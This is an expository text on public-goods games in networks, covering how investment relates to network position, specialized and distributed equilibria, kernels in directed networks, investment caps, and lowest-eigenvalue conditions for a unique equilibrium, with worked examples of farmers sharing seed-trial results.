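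Someone with more neighbours can even invest more than someone with fewer. Suppose Leela has two neighbours, who each have two other neighbours linked to nobody else. At δ = 0.4, Leela's neighbours invest nothing, because each has three neighbours who invest 1, and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 is more than the target of 1. Leela gets no help from them, so she invests her full target. Two people linked only to each other would each invest 0.71 at the same δ, despite having fewer neighbours than Leela.

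Two people's investments can be ranked with certainty when one person's neighbours include all of the other's. Bramoullé and Kranton show that, if the two have the same target, the one with more neighbours never invests more under substitutes with δ below 1, and never invests less under complements. When the two aren't linked to each other, this is because the one with more neighbours receives everything the other receives, plus whatever the extra neighbours provide. The result holds even when some people are inactive, but in many networks few pairs can be compared this way.

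There is also a way to see the substitutes case without alternating signs. Suppose that everyone's investment replaced everyone else's, and then correct for the pairs who aren't linked. Each person's equation becomes

(1 − δ)x_i = t − δX + δ × (total investment of the people i is not linked to).

This has the same form as Ballester and colleagues' game, with missing links acting as the complements. Investment is therefore proportional to Bonacich centrality in the network of missing links, with a discount of δ/(1 − δ) per step. Under substitutes, this means poorly connected people invest most. In a star of four people, where one person in the centre is linked to the other three, the centre has no missing links and has a centrality of 1. Each outer person lacks a link to the other two, and at δ = 0.2 has a centrality of 2. Each outer person therefore invests twice as much as the centre, 0.91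 against 0.45.

### Finding out who is active

When δ is larger, some people may receive so much from their neighbours that they invest nothing, and the formula for the whole network no longer applies. Bramoullé and colleagues give a test that covers every case. It works as a procedure:

1. Guess which people are active, and set everyone else's investment to zero.
2. Solve the equations for the active people alone, using only the links among them: (I + δG_A)x_A = t_A, where A marks the active group.
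3. Check that each of them invests a positive amount.
4. Check that each inactive person i receives at least their target from active neighbours, so that δ Σ_j g_ij x_j ≥ t_i.

The guesses that pass give exactly the Nash equilibria. For almost every value of δ, each guess gives at most one equilibrium, so trying every guess finds them all.

Each person is either active or not, so n people allow 2ⁿ guesses about who is active, which is 16 for four people and more than a billion for 30. Bramoullé and colleagues point out that no method of finding every equilibrium can avoid this exponential growth in work in general, because the number of equilibria can also grow exponentially with the number of people, and just listing them would take too long.

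In simple networks, a short argument rules out most of the guesses about who is active. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) shows that in a line with targets of 1 and δ below 1, the people at the ends are always active. Each has only one neighbour, who invests at most 1, so they receive less than their target. Two inactive people are never next to each other, because each would have at most one active neighbour and would also receive less than their target.

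For a line of four people, that leaves three of the 16 guesses: everyone is active, only the second person is inactive, or only the third is. The table shows the test for each.

| Guess | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Everyone active** | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8. Equilibrium. | 0.86, 0.17, 0.17, 0.86. Equilibrium. |
| **Second person inactive** | 1, 0, 0.67, 0.67. The second person receives 0.83 and wants to invest 0.17. Not an equilibrium. | 1, 0, 0.56, 0.56. The second person receives 1.24 and wants to invest nothing. Equilibrium. |
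| **Third person inactive** | Mirror image of the row above. Not an equilibrium. | Mirror image of the row above. Equilibrium. |

With the second person inactive, the first has no active neighbour and invests the full target. The third and fourth form a linked pair and invest 1/(1 + δ) each. The second person receives δ times the sum of what the first and third invest. This amount reaches the target when δ is at the threshold of about 0.618 from the first section. Above that threshold, the line's lowest eigenvalue is large enough in absolute value to allow more than one equilibrium, and only the two uneven ones are stable under small disturbances.

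In the uneven equilibria, the first and fourth people invest different amounts, one 1 and the other 0.56, even though both are at an end of the line and have the same target. Which of them invests more depends on which equilibrium the group is in.

In a line of five where everyone is active, the second and fourth persons each invest (1 − 2δ)/(1 − 3δ²), which falls to zero at δ = 0.5. When δ is 0.5 or higher, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 is an equilibrium. Misiak and Dziubiński show that everyone in a line of any length is active when δ is below 0.5. This bound cannot be higher for lines in general, because the second and fourth persons in a line of five stop investing at δ = 0.5.

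### The star

In a star, the same test shows how much the person in the centre can leave to others. With four people and targets of 1, if everyone is active, the centre invests

(1 − 3δ)/(1 − 3δ²)

and each outer person invests

(1 − δ)/(1 − 3δ²).

At δ = 0.2, the centre invests 0.45 and each outer person invests 0.91. At δ = 0.3, they invest 0.14 and 0.96. At δ = 1/3, the centre stops investing because the three outer people together supply 3 × 1/3 = 1, its whole target. For δ between 1/3 and 1, the only equilibrium is for the centre to invest nothing and each outer person to invest 1.

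With more outer people, the centre stops investing at a lower δ. In a star of n people the threshold is 1/(n − 1), so with ten outer people the centre stops at δ = 0.1, where each outer person's investment replaces only a tenth of a unit of the centre's own.

Applying the matrix formula to the four-person star at δ = 0.5 gives −2 for the centre and 2 for each outer person. These numbers solve the equations, but nobody can run a negative number of seed tests. In the actual equilibrium, the centre invests 0 and each outer person invests 1. If neighbours share the good, the centre enjoys 1.5 units without investing, while each outer person invests 1 unit and enjoys 1.

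With complements at δ = −0.3, the centre invests 2.60 and the outer people 1.78, so the best-connected person does the most.

### Whom one depends on and whom one influences

So far, links have run both ways, so each person affects the same people who affect them. In many real settings, the two groups differ. For example, a whole village may learn from a farmer whose field lies beside the road to market, even if that farmer never sees anyone else's crop.

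Naghizadeh and Liu allow for such one-way links. They show that if everyone is active, each person's investment is their alpha-centrality in the network of dependence, where each person's links point to the people whose investments affect them. Alpha-centrality generalises Bonacich's score to one-way links and lets each person start with a different value, here their target. The network of influence, which reverses every link, does not enter the formula because each person weighs only their own benefit and cost. It matters only for what would be best for the group.

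In one of the paper's examples, three people each have a target investment of 1. Person 1 depends on persons 2 and 3, person 2 depends on person 1, and person 3 depends on nobody. If each unit from someone they depend on replaces 0.2 of a person's own investment, the three invest 0.63, 0.88 and 1. If person 1 instead benefits twice as much from person 3's investment, so that each unit replaces 0.4, person 1 cuts back to 0.42. Person 2 then gets less support from person 1 and increases their investment to 0.92. Person 3 still invests 1.

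If person 3 also depended on person 1, the change would feed back to person 3. Person 1's cut would leave person 3 with less support, so person 3 would invest a little more. A change reaches a person if a walk along lines of dependence leads from that person to where the change occurred.

Influence does matter for a policy's effects. Golub notes that, in a game of complements, the effect of raising one person's target on the group's total investment is also a Bonacich centrality, but in the network with the links reversed. The people who invest the most depend heavily on others, but changing a person's target affects the total most when others depend heavily on that person, directly or through a chain.

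### Where the centrality formula stops applying

Investment equals a common target times a score for position only when everyone has the same target. When targets differ, Ballester and colleagues use a weighted score in which each walk counts in proportion to the target of the person it ends at. This score still applies only when everyone is active, which is less common with unequal targets. With δ = 0.5, Asha and Ravi are both active only if the larger target is less than twice the smaller. If Asha's target is 3 and Ravi's is 1, she invests 3 and he invests nothing. When investments are substitutes, either person in any linked pair can end up investing nothing if the other's target is high enough.

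When some people are inactive, the formula still holds for the active people if it is applied only to the network among them. In the uneven equilibrium of the four-person line, the active people are one isolated person and one linked pair, and their investments of 1, 0.56 and 0.56 equal their centralities in that smaller network. But using the formula this way requires already knowing who is active. Bramoullé and Kranton wrote in 2015 that little was known about how investment relates to network position when some people are inactive.

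Ballester and colleagues' theorem covers a smaller range of δ than the matrix solution. Bramoullé and colleagues work out that, for pure substitutes, it applies only when δ is below 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the highest eigenvalue of the network of missing links. For the four-person star the limit is 1/3, which is also the δ at which the centre stops investing. For the four-person line the limit is about 0.38, even though everyone on the line invests in some equilibrium for every δ below 1.

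The matrix formula can also hold when the sum over walks does not converge. Naghizadeh and Liu state that the sum always converges for their games, but one of their own examples is an exception. In it, two people are linked, and each unit one invests replaces two units of the other's investment. The matrix formula correctly gives an equilibrium in which each invests 1/3, but the sum 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + ⋯ diverges.

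An upper limit on investment has much the same effect as the floor at zero. Bramoullé and Kranton give an example with complements in which two tight communities are connected by a link between one member of each. With δ = −0.25 and targets of 1, the two connecting people invest 6.67 each and everyone else invests 5.33. If nobody can invest more than 6, the limit binds only the two connecting people, but everyone else's investment also falls, to 5.

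Bramoullé and colleagues point out that studies of peer effects usually estimate the matrix solution directly and ignore the fact that smoking or study time can't be negative. The estimated model then often predicts negative amounts, as the formula did for the centre of the star, and the estimates of peer effects can be wrong. They recommend building the floor of zero into the model. Researchers must then find out who is active, as before, and allow for more than one equilibrium.

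## What happens when a neighbour's investment fully replaces one's own?

In their 2007 model, Bramoullé and Kranton set δ at 1, so a farmer who can read the results of a seed trial over the fence gains nothing by repeating it. If everyone has a target of 1, the best reply is

x_i = max(0, 1 − S_i),

where S_i is again the total investment of player i's neighbours.

As before, everyone who invests ends up with exactly their target of 1 unit, counting what their neighbours supply. Everyone else gets at least 1 unit from their neighbours.

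### Specialized, distributed and hybrid equilibria

Bramoullé and Kranton sort the equilibria by who invests. In a specialized equilibrium, each person is either a specialist who invests the full target or a free-rider who invests nothing. In a distributed equilibrium, everyone invests something. Any other equilibrium is a hybrid, in which at least one person invests nothing and at least one invests only part of the target.

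The lecture slides *Play on networks 1* (2005) give three equilibria for four farmers who can all see each other's fields. One farmer can test 1 unit while the others test nothing, all four can test 1/4 each, or one can test 1/4 and another 3/4 while the other two test nothing. Each farmer can use all the tests, so the total has to be 1, but any split of that total is an equilibrium.

Fewer splits work when some people aren't linked. In a line of four, the person at each end has only one neighbour, and the two of them must invest exactly 1 between them, so the whole line always invests 2. If the second person invests anything, the third must invest nothing, because the first two people already provide the 1 unit the second person needs. The fourth must then invest 1.

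In the last section, this line had an uneven equilibrium at δ = 0.8, with investments of 1, 0, 0.56 and 0.56. At δ = 1 the investments become 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which is a hybrid equilibrium. The last two people could now split their one unit in any other way, including 1 and 0, which gives a specialized equilibrium.

### Who the specialists can be

An independent set is a group of people with no links among them. It is maximal if nobody else could join without creating a link inside the group, which means that everyone outside is linked to at least one member. Bramoullé and Kranton showed that a profile in which each person invests 1 or 0 is an equilibrium exactly when the people who invest form a maximal independent set. The proof takes four steps:

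1. Take any specialized equilibrium. No two specialists are linked, because each would receive 1 from the other and would prefer to invest nothing.
2. Every free-rider is linked to a specialist, because otherwise they would receive nothing and would want to invest 1. The specialists therefore form a maximal independent set.
3. Now start from any maximal independent set, and let its members invest 1 and everyone else 0. The members have no links to each other, so they receive nothing, and investing 1 is their best reply.
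4. Everyone else is linked to at least one member and so receives at least 1. Their best reply is to invest nothing.

Every network with two-way links has a maximal independent set, so it also has a specialized equilibrium. You can build such a set by picking any person, ruling out their neighbours, and repeating with whoever is left until nobody remains.

Anyone can be picked first, so every person is a specialist in some equilibrium. Two linked people are never both specialists in the same equilibrium, so any network with at least one link has at least two specialized equilibria.

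In a star, starting with the centre rules out everyone else, so the centre invests 1 alone. Starting with an outer person rules out only the centre, so every outer person ends up investing 1. These are the star's only two equilibria. With a hundred outer people, total investment is 1 in the first and 100 in the second. When the interaction was weak, a person's position determined how much they invested, but here the best-connected person may make the entire investment or none of it.

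Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, proved that no equilibrium has higher total investment than the specialized one in which the largest possible independent set invests. *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (2025) describes such equilibria as those with the least free-riding. Pandit and Kulkarni also showed that in networks without cycles, some specialized equilibrium always has the lowest total investment, but this need not be true in other networks.

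The proof depends on full replacement and equal targets. If δ is below 1, a free-rider with m specialist neighbours receives only mδ times the target, so they need at least 1/δ such neighbours. At δ = 0.5, a free-rider needs two, so a linked pair has no specialized equilibrium.

If targets differ, some maximal independent sets no longer give an equilibrium. Suppose Asha and Ravi are neighbours with targets of 1.1 and 1. If Ravi invested his full target, Asha would still be 0.1 short, so in the only equilibrium she invests 1.1 and he invests nothing. A specialized equilibrium still exists in every network with two-way links. One can find it by picking people in order of their targets, highest first, and ruling out the neighbours of each person picked. Everyone ruled out then has a specialist neighbour whose target is at least as high as their own.

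### The circle of four

Suppose four farms surround a pond, to its north, east, south and west, and each farmer sees only the two neighbouring fields. The north and south farmers both see the east and west fields, so they receive the same amount and must invest the same amount as each other. The same holds for the east and west farmers.

If the north and south farmers invest nothing, the east and west farmers receive nothing and invest 1 each. If the east and west farmers invest nothing, the north and south farmers invest 1 each. The only other possibility is that all four invest. If the north and south farmers each invest a, and the east and west farmers each invest b, then a = 1 − 2b and b = 1 − 2a, which gives a = b = 1/3.

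The circle of four therefore has exactly three equilibria. In two of them, one pair of opposite farmers invests 1 each, for a total of 2, and the two free-riders each have 2 units to use, twice the target. In the third, everyone invests 1/3, for a total of 4/3.

A linked pair, by contrast, can split the 1 unit in any way. On the circle, if one farmer invests less, both neighbours fall short. If both make up the difference, the first farmer gets back twice what they cut and has more than they need.

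### How common continua are

An unbroken range of equilibria, like the splits between Asha and Ravi, is called a continuum. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, found that most networks have one at δ = 1. In that case, a network has a continuum if two of its maximal independent sets are the same size and share all but one member.

To see why, suppose Asha belongs only to the first of these sets and Ravi only to the second. Everyone outside the second set is linked to someone in it. Asha isn't linked to any of the shared members, so she must be linked to Ravi. Let the shared members invest 1 each, and let Asha and Ravi split 1 unit in any way. Everyone else is linked either to a shared member or to both Asha and Ravi, so their neighbours invest at least 1 in total.

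Bervoets and Faure checked this condition on every connected network of four to ten people, counting networks with the same shape once. It held for 4 of the 6 networks of four people and for 11,653,418 of the 11,716,571 networks of ten, or 99.5%. They suspect the share approaches 100% as networks grow, but could not prove it.

These shares are lower bounds, because some networks fail the condition and still have a continuum. In the circle of six, everyone has exactly 1 unit to use if the investments around the circle are a, b, c, a, b, c, with a + b + c = 1. This single continuum contains equilibria of all three kinds:

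| Investments around the circle of six | Kind of equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Specialized |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Hybrid |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Distributed |

For most real groups, the 99.5% figure probably overstates the problem, because continua of equilibria depend on exact equality. Asha and Ravi had a single equilibrium with targets of 1.1 and 1. They would also have only one with equal targets and δ = 0.99, and each would invest about 0.50. By contrast, the circle of four would still have multiple equilibria if one farmer's target were 1.1, including one in which the north and south farmers do all the testing and one in which the east and west farmers do.

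### Why there can be so many equilibria

The number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of separate parts of a network that can each settle in more than one way. Two separate circles of four people have 3 × 3 = 9 equilibria, because each circle has three. Ten circles, with 40 people in all, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

All 59,049 combinations remain equilibria if the circles are connected by a newcomer linked to all 40 people. Each circle invests at least 4/3 in total, whichever equilibrium it is in, so the newcomer receives more than 1 and invests nothing. There is also one more equilibrium, in which the newcomer invests 1 and nobody else invests anything.

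Adding one person therefore connects the whole network without reducing the number of equilibria. Someone who knew all the links and all the targets still could not predict which of the 40 people would invest.

### One-way links

*Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends Bramoullé and Kranton's model to the one-way links described in the last section, where one person can depend on another's investment without the other depending on theirs.

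With such links, the group that replaces the maximal independent set is a kernel, a term from graph theory for a set of people such that

- no member depends on another member, and
- everyone outside the set depends on at least one member.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the idea of a kernel in 1944, in their founding work on game theory. Huang and colleagues show that a profile in which each player invests either one or zero is an equilibrium exactly when the players who invest form a kernel. The proof follows the same steps as before, with "depends on" in place of "is linked to". If all links run both ways, a kernel is a maximal independent set.

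Some networks have no kernel. Suppose Asha can see only Ravi's field, Ravi can see only Meera's, and Meera can see only Asha's. If Asha tests 1 unit, Meera tests nothing. Ravi then learns nothing from Meera and tests 1 unit himself, so Asha should have tested nothing. If Asha tests nothing, the same reasoning shows that she should have tested 1 unit, so this network has no specialized equilibrium.

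There is still an equilibrium, in which each farmer invests 0.5 and receives 0.5 from the field they can see. It is the only one, because Asha's investment is 1 minus Ravi's, Ravi's is 1 minus Meera's, and Meera's is 1 minus Asha's. Asha's investment x must therefore equal 1 − x, so x = 1/2.

With four people in a one-way cycle, the same substitutions end in x = x, which is true for any x. The investments can then be a, 1 − a, a, 1 − a for any a from 0 to 1, including 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. A full investment by one person means none by the next, and this alternation can continue all the way round the cycle only if the number of people is even.

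Huang and colleagues use existing theorems about kernels to extend this pattern to larger networks. Richardson proved in 1946 that a network has a kernel if it has no cycles of odd length, counting only cycles that follow the direction of the links. A network has at most one kernel if all its cycles are odd, and exactly one if it has no cycles. A two-way link counts as a cycle of two people, so networks without cycles have only one-way links.

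A network with an odd cycle can still have a kernel. If Ravi could also see Asha's field, Asha could test 1 unit and the other two could free-ride on her. There is no known simple condition that separates all networks with a kernel from those without one, and deciding whether a given network has one is computationally hard in general, as a later section explains.

In a network without cycles, we can work out who invests step by step. Someone who depends on nobody must invest 1, and everyone who depends on that person can free-ride. Once these people are set aside, someone among the rest depends on nobody who is left, so the same step can be repeated. For example, if each village on a river benefits only from cleaning by the village just upstream, the first village cleans, the second free-rides, the third cleans, and so on down to the sea. If each village benefits from all the cleaning upstream,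 only the first one cleans. Each case has only one equilibrium because each village's choice follows from the choices made upstream.

The method also helps with other networks. Huang and colleagues add a step that sets aside people nobody else depends on, since their choices cannot affect anyone else. One of their examples has eight people, five of whom form a one-way cycle, so Richardson's theorem does not apply. Two rounds of the method determine the choices of everyone except two people who depend on each other. Either can be the specialist, so the network has exactly two specialized equilibria.

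De la Vega proved in 1990 that if each possible one-way link in a network exists independently with the same fixed probability, the chance that the network has a kernel approaches 1 as the number of people grows. With a fixed probability, the number of others each person depends on grows in proportion to the population. At 5%, a person depends on about 5 others in a village of 100 and about 500 in a town of 10,000. People's contacts don't grow this way, and the theorem does not cover networks in which everyone has a handful of contacts regardless of population.

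### Making one-way links mutual

A specialized equilibrium remains an equilibrium when a one-way link becomes two-way. Free-riders receive at least as much as before. Specialists receive nothing new, because they have no links to one another in either direction, so any new link to them comes from a free-rider, who invests nothing.

New equilibria can also appear when one-way links become two-way. Asha, Ravi and Meera have no specialized equilibrium when all three links run one way. They have one if a single link becomes two-way, two if a second does, and three if all do, because any one of them can then supply the other two. Huang and colleagues call this change to two-way links greater reciprocity, and conclude that for a given pattern of links, a network with only one-way links is the least likely to have a specialized equilibrium.

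The result doesn't extend to other equilibria. If all three links become two-way while each farmer tests half a unit, each receives a total of one unit from the other two and wants to stop testing. The result also doesn't extend to a new link between two people who had none, because if both were specialists, each would now have a reason to cut back.

### A cap on each person's investment

So far, anyone could supply the whole target alone. A farmer with little land to spare may not be able to, and the same goes for people short of money, time or skill. Allouch and King (2019), in *Constrained public goods in networks*, study this case by limiting each person's investment to 1 while letting the target, which they call k, be 1 or more. The best reply is then

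x_i = max(0, min(1, k − S_i)).

In one kind of equilibrium, everyone invests either the cap of 1 unit or nothing. A person invests the full unit if their neighbours supply at most k − 1 in total, and nothing if their neighbours supply at least k. If k is a whole number, the investors must form a group in which each member has at most k − 1 neighbours inside the group, while everyone outside has at least k neighbours in it. For k = 1, this group is a maximal independent set. Graph theorists showed in 2001 that every network with two-way links contains such a group, so these networks always have an equilibrium of this kind when k is a whole number.

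If k is not a whole number, they may not. Suppose four people are all linked to each other and k is 1.5. With one investor, the other three receive 1 and want to add 0.5. With two investors, each of them receives 1 from the other and wants to cut back to 0.5. Neither works, and with more investors there would be even more reason to cut back. The equilibria are the splits of a total of 1.5 in which nobody exceeds 1, such as 1, 0.5, 0, 0, so somebody always invests an amount between nothing and the cap. The table gives the number of equilibria without such an in-between investor for four people who are all linked:

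| Target k | Who invests the cap | Number of equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Any one person | 4 |
| 2 | Any two people | 6 |
| 3 | Any three people | 4 |
| 4 or more | Everyone | 1 |
| Below 4 and not a whole number | No such equilibrium | 0 |

A cap can also stop one person from supplying everyone. In a star of four, the centre could do this without a cap, but not with a cap of 1 and a target k above 1, because an outer person who received 1 from the centre would still want more. If k is 2, the outer people invest 1 each and the centre invests nothing, because it can already use their 3 units. Each outer person has only 1 unit, half of what they want. If k is 3.5, the outer people still invest 1 each, and the centre adds 0.5.

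In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025) limit how many people can share the good instead of how much each person invests. Each player decides whether to buy an indivisible good, and each buyer chooses a limited number of neighbours to share it with. A person with an investing neighbour may therefore still have to buy the good themselves.

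## When is there only one equilibrium?

Most networks have many equilibria at δ = 1, while the examples with a small δ had one each. The model predicts what each person will invest only when there is one equilibrium. Otherwise, it gives a list of possibilities.

When investments are substitutes, there is always at least one equilibrium. Nobody wants to invest less than zero or more than their target, and each person's best reply changes continuously with other people's investments. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees a set of investments in which everyone's choice is a best reply to everyone else's. Naghizadeh and Liu show that an equilibrium also always exists when links run one way or differ in strength.

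### One function for everyone's choices

To find out when there is only one equilibrium, Bramoullé and colleagues put everyone's incentives into a single function:

φ(x) = xᵀt − ½ xᵀ(I + δG)x.

The first term adds up each person's investment times their target. For Asha and Ravi, with targets of 1 and investments x and y, the whole function is

φ = x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 − δxy.

If only Asha changes her investment, the terms of φ that change are x − x²/2 − δxy, which is her linear-quadratic payoff. The same is true for Ravi. So whenever one player changes their investment, φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. A function with this property is called a potential function, an idea that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed in 1996. Nobody in the game tries to maximise φ, and it doesn't measure the group's welfare. φ doesn't track payoffs in the benefit-minus-cost game, but that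 game has the same best replies as the linear-quadratic game and so the same equilibria.

When person i invests slightly more, φ changes at the rate t_i − x_i − δS_i, where S_i is again the neighbours' total. If nobody can raise φ by changing only their own investment, this rate must be zero for anyone who invests a positive amount, and zero or negative for anyone who invests nothing, since they can't invest less. These are the first-order conditions for a maximum of φ over non-negative investments. They require active people to invest t_i − δS_i and inactive people to have δS_i ≥ t_i, which is the best reply. The equilibria are therefore exactly the points that meet the first-order conditions.

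Such a point need not be a peak. In Naghizadeh and Liu's example of a linked pair with δ = 2, both people invest 1/3 at one equilibrium, as an earlier section showed, and at two others one person invests 1 and the other nothing. The value of φ is 1/2 at the two uneven equilibria and 1/3 at the even one, which is a saddle point. From there, φ falls if both people invest a little more, but rises if one invests more and the other less by the same amount. Neither person can raise φ alone, so the saddle point is still an equilibrium.

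### The lowest-eigenvalue condition

There can be only one equilibrium if φ bends downwards in every direction, because it then has a single peak and no passes. Let ε be a list of changes in investment, one per person. Along the direction ε, the second derivative of φ is

−(Σ_i ε_i² + δ Σ_i Σ_j g_ij ε_i ε_j).

The squares always bend φ downwards. The double sum can bend it upwards when linked people move in opposite directions, since ε_i ε_j is then negative. If the squares add up to 1, the lowest possible value of the double sum is λmin(G), the lowest eigenvalue. So φ bends downwards in every direction exactly when 1 + δλmin(G) is above zero, or

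|λmin(G)| < 1/δ.

Bramoullé and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique whenever this condition holds. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose there are two different equilibria, x and y, and move in a straight line from x to y.
2. At the start, φ is not rising. A small change by an active person has no effect on φ, and an inactive person can only go up, which doesn't raise it.
3. By the same reasoning, φ is not rising at the start of the return journey from y to x. On the way from x to y, it is therefore not falling on arrival.
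4. Because φ bends downwards along the whole line, its slope must be lower at y than at x. The slope at x is zero or negative, so φ must be falling on arrival at y, which contradicts step 3.

The targets do not affect the curvature of φ, so the condition is the same for any targets. It also applies when links differ in strength or when some are substitutes and others complements, as long as each link has the same strength in both directions.

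For a linked pair, the lowest eigenvalue is −1, so the equilibrium is unique for δ below 1. For the line of four, it is about −1.618, which gives the threshold of about 0.618 from earlier sections. Exactly at that threshold, φ is flat in one direction, and the line has a continuum of equilibria. These range from investments of 1, 0, 0.62 and 0.62 to their mirror image, and all have a total of 2.24. Bramoullé and colleagues show that all equilibria have the same total whenever |λmin(G)| equals 1/δ.

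### How it compares with earlier conditions

Economists already had two conditions for uniqueness. The more general one requires best replies to be a contraction, meaning that any two starting points move closer together each time everyone replies at once. Here, that requires δ to be below 1/λmax(G), where λmax(G) is the largest eigenvalue of G. The other condition, from Ballester and colleagues' theorem, sets a limit on δ that depends on the network of missing links.

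The table gives the value of δ below which each condition guarantees a single equilibrium, and the value at which further equilibria appear when all targets are 1. The last two networks each have six people and nine links. The prism consists of two triangles, with each member of one linked to a different member of the other. The complete bipartite network has two sides of three people, with each person linked to everyone on the other side and no one on their own.

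| Network | Contraction | Ballester and colleagues | Lowest eigenvalue | Actual threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four people, all linked | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line of four | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Star of four | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Prism | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Complete bipartite, three a side | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Bramoullé and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue condition is never stricter than the other two. It allows a larger δ than the contraction condition unless some connected component of the network can be split into two sides with no links within either side. It allows a larger δ than the condition of Ballester and colleagues if, for example, everyone is linked to fewer than half of the group.

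The contraction condition is stricter than uniqueness requires because it also rules out networks where investments can cycle even though there is only one equilibrium. Suppose four people are all linked and δ = 0.5. If they all start at 0 and reply at the same time, they jump to 1, then back to 0, and so on forever. But the only equilibrium is for each to invest 0.4. The highest eigenvalue measures how strongly a network amplifies changes that everyone makes in the same direction. With substitutes, such changes can make people overshoot, but further equilibria come from neighbours moving in opposite directions, and the lowest eigenvalue measures how strongly the network amplifies those moves.

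The condition of Ballester and colleagues still gives something extra, because it also guarantees that everyone is active.

### Where the condition is exact

If everyone has a target of 1 and the same number of neighbours, k, there is a unique equilibrium if and only if |λmin(G)| is below 1/δ. Everyone investing 1/(1 + kδ) is an equilibrium at every δ. When |λmin(G)| is above 1/δ, φ bends upwards in some direction, so from any point where everyone invests a positive amount, a small move in that direction or the opposite one would raise φ. No such point can therefore be a maximum. But φ has a maximum among the allowed investments, and every maximum is an equilibrium, so there must be a second equilibrium in which somebody invests nothing.

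In other networks the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The star of four has one equilibrium for every δ below 1, although the condition guarantees this only up to 0.58. The gap arises because the condition ignores targets. Suppose δ is 0.7 and the centre's target is 2 instead of 1, while the outer people's targets stay at 1. The star now has three equilibria:

- The centre invests 2 and the outer people nothing, because each of them receives 1.4.
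- The outer people invest 1 each and the centre nothing, because it receives 2.1.
- The centre invests 0.21 and each outer person 0.85.

Naghizadeh and Liu show that this happens in general. For networks with two-way links, the game has exactly one equilibrium for every possible set of targets if and only if |λmin(G)| < 1/δ. No weaker condition on the network alone can therefore guarantee a single equilibrium. If the targets are also known, we can sometimes show that there is only one equilibrium even when the condition fails, as with Asha and Ravi when their targets were 1.1 and 1.

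### Which networks have many equilibria

The lowest eigenvalue comes from the pattern of investment changes in which linked people move in opposite directions as much as possible. This pattern divides people into those who invest more and those who invest less. Links between the two groups make the eigenvalue more negative, and links within a group make it less negative. Two-sided networks, where every link runs between the groups, therefore amplify free-riding most.

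The prism and the complete bipartite network show how much the arrangement of links matters, since everyone has three neighbours in both. In the bipartite network, investment can rise on one side and fall on the other with no links within either side to dampen the change, and the lowest eigenvalue is −3. Any split of the prism into two groups leaves some links within a group, and its lowest eigenvalue is −2. If one person in the bipartite network invests a little more, each of their three neighbours responds by the full amount. In the prism, two of those neighbours are linked to each other, so they share the adjustment.

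At δ = 0.4, the prism's only equilibrium is for everyone to invest 0.45. The bipartite network has this equilibrium and two others, in which one side invests 1 each and the other side nothing. The prism has uneven equilibria only above δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, for example, two unlinked people, one in each triangle, can invest nothing. The four others then form a line and invest 0.81, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.81.

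Removing a link can make multiple equilibria more likely. Bramoullé and colleagues cut one link inside a triangle of the prism, between two people who move the same way in the pattern of changes. This lowers the lowest eigenvalue from −2 to about −2.22, so a single equilibrium is guaranteed only for δ below 0.45, down from 0.5. They prove that cutting links within the two groups, or adding links between them, never brings the lowest eigenvalue closer to zero.

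They also give a lower bound on |λmin(G)| that needs only a count of links. For any division of the n people into two groups, |λmin(G)| is at least 2/n × (links between the groups − links inside them). For the bipartite network, this gives 2/6 × 9 = 3, which is the exact value. Among all networks of n people, the one with the most negative eigenvalue is the complete bipartite network with sides as equal as possible, for which |λmin| is n/2 if n is even. Any game with δ below 2/n therefore has a single equilibrium, whatever the network. With 20 people, any δ below 0.1 is enough.

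The number of links alone is a poor guide to whether there is only one equilibrium. In a circle of 19 people, each linked to the k nearest (half on each side), |λmin| mostly rises and then mostly falls as k grows from 2 to 18. It is about 2 at k = 2, peaks at about 4 at k = 14, and is 1 at k = 18, when everyone is linked. The guarantee of a single equilibrium therefore covers δ up to about 0.5 at k = 2, about 0.25 at k = 14, and 1 at k = 18.

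Where the links go can determine whether research is spread out or concentrated. Bramoullé and colleagues take two towns of four firms each, with the firms in each town linked in a ring, and add four links so that every firm has three. If all four new links run between the towns, the lowest eigenvalue is −3. If two of them stay within the towns instead, it is about −2.24. At δ = 0.4, the network with more local links has one equilibrium, in which all eight firms do the same amount of research. The other network also has equilibria in which four firms do all the research and the other four do none.

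In some kinds of network, the lowest eigenvalue never falls below a fixed bound, however large the network grows. *On the private provision of public goods on networks* (Allouch, 2015) gives the example of overlapping clubs, where everyone belongs to exactly two clubs, two people are linked if they share a club, and no two people share both. Adding up the changes in investment ε_i within each club, squaring each total and summing the squares gives 2Σ_i ε_i² + Σ_i Σ_j g_ij ε_i ε_j. This sum is never negative, so the lowest eigenvalue is at least −2 and there is only one equilibrium for δ below 1/2. The prism is such a network, with its two triangles and the three linked pairs that join them as the clubs.

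### Complements

With complements, there is exactly one equilibrium when |δ| times the highest eigenvalue of G, λmax(G), is below 1, because φ is then strictly concave. When |δ|λmax(G) is above 1, there may be no equilibrium. For example, if two linked people have targets of 1 and δ = −2, they would keep responding to each other by raising their investments, from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and upwards without end.

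Naghizadeh and Liu prove that if a game of complements has an equilibrium for every possible set of targets, it never has more than one. This also holds with one-way links, where the condition for existence and uniqueness is that |δ| times the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue is below 1.

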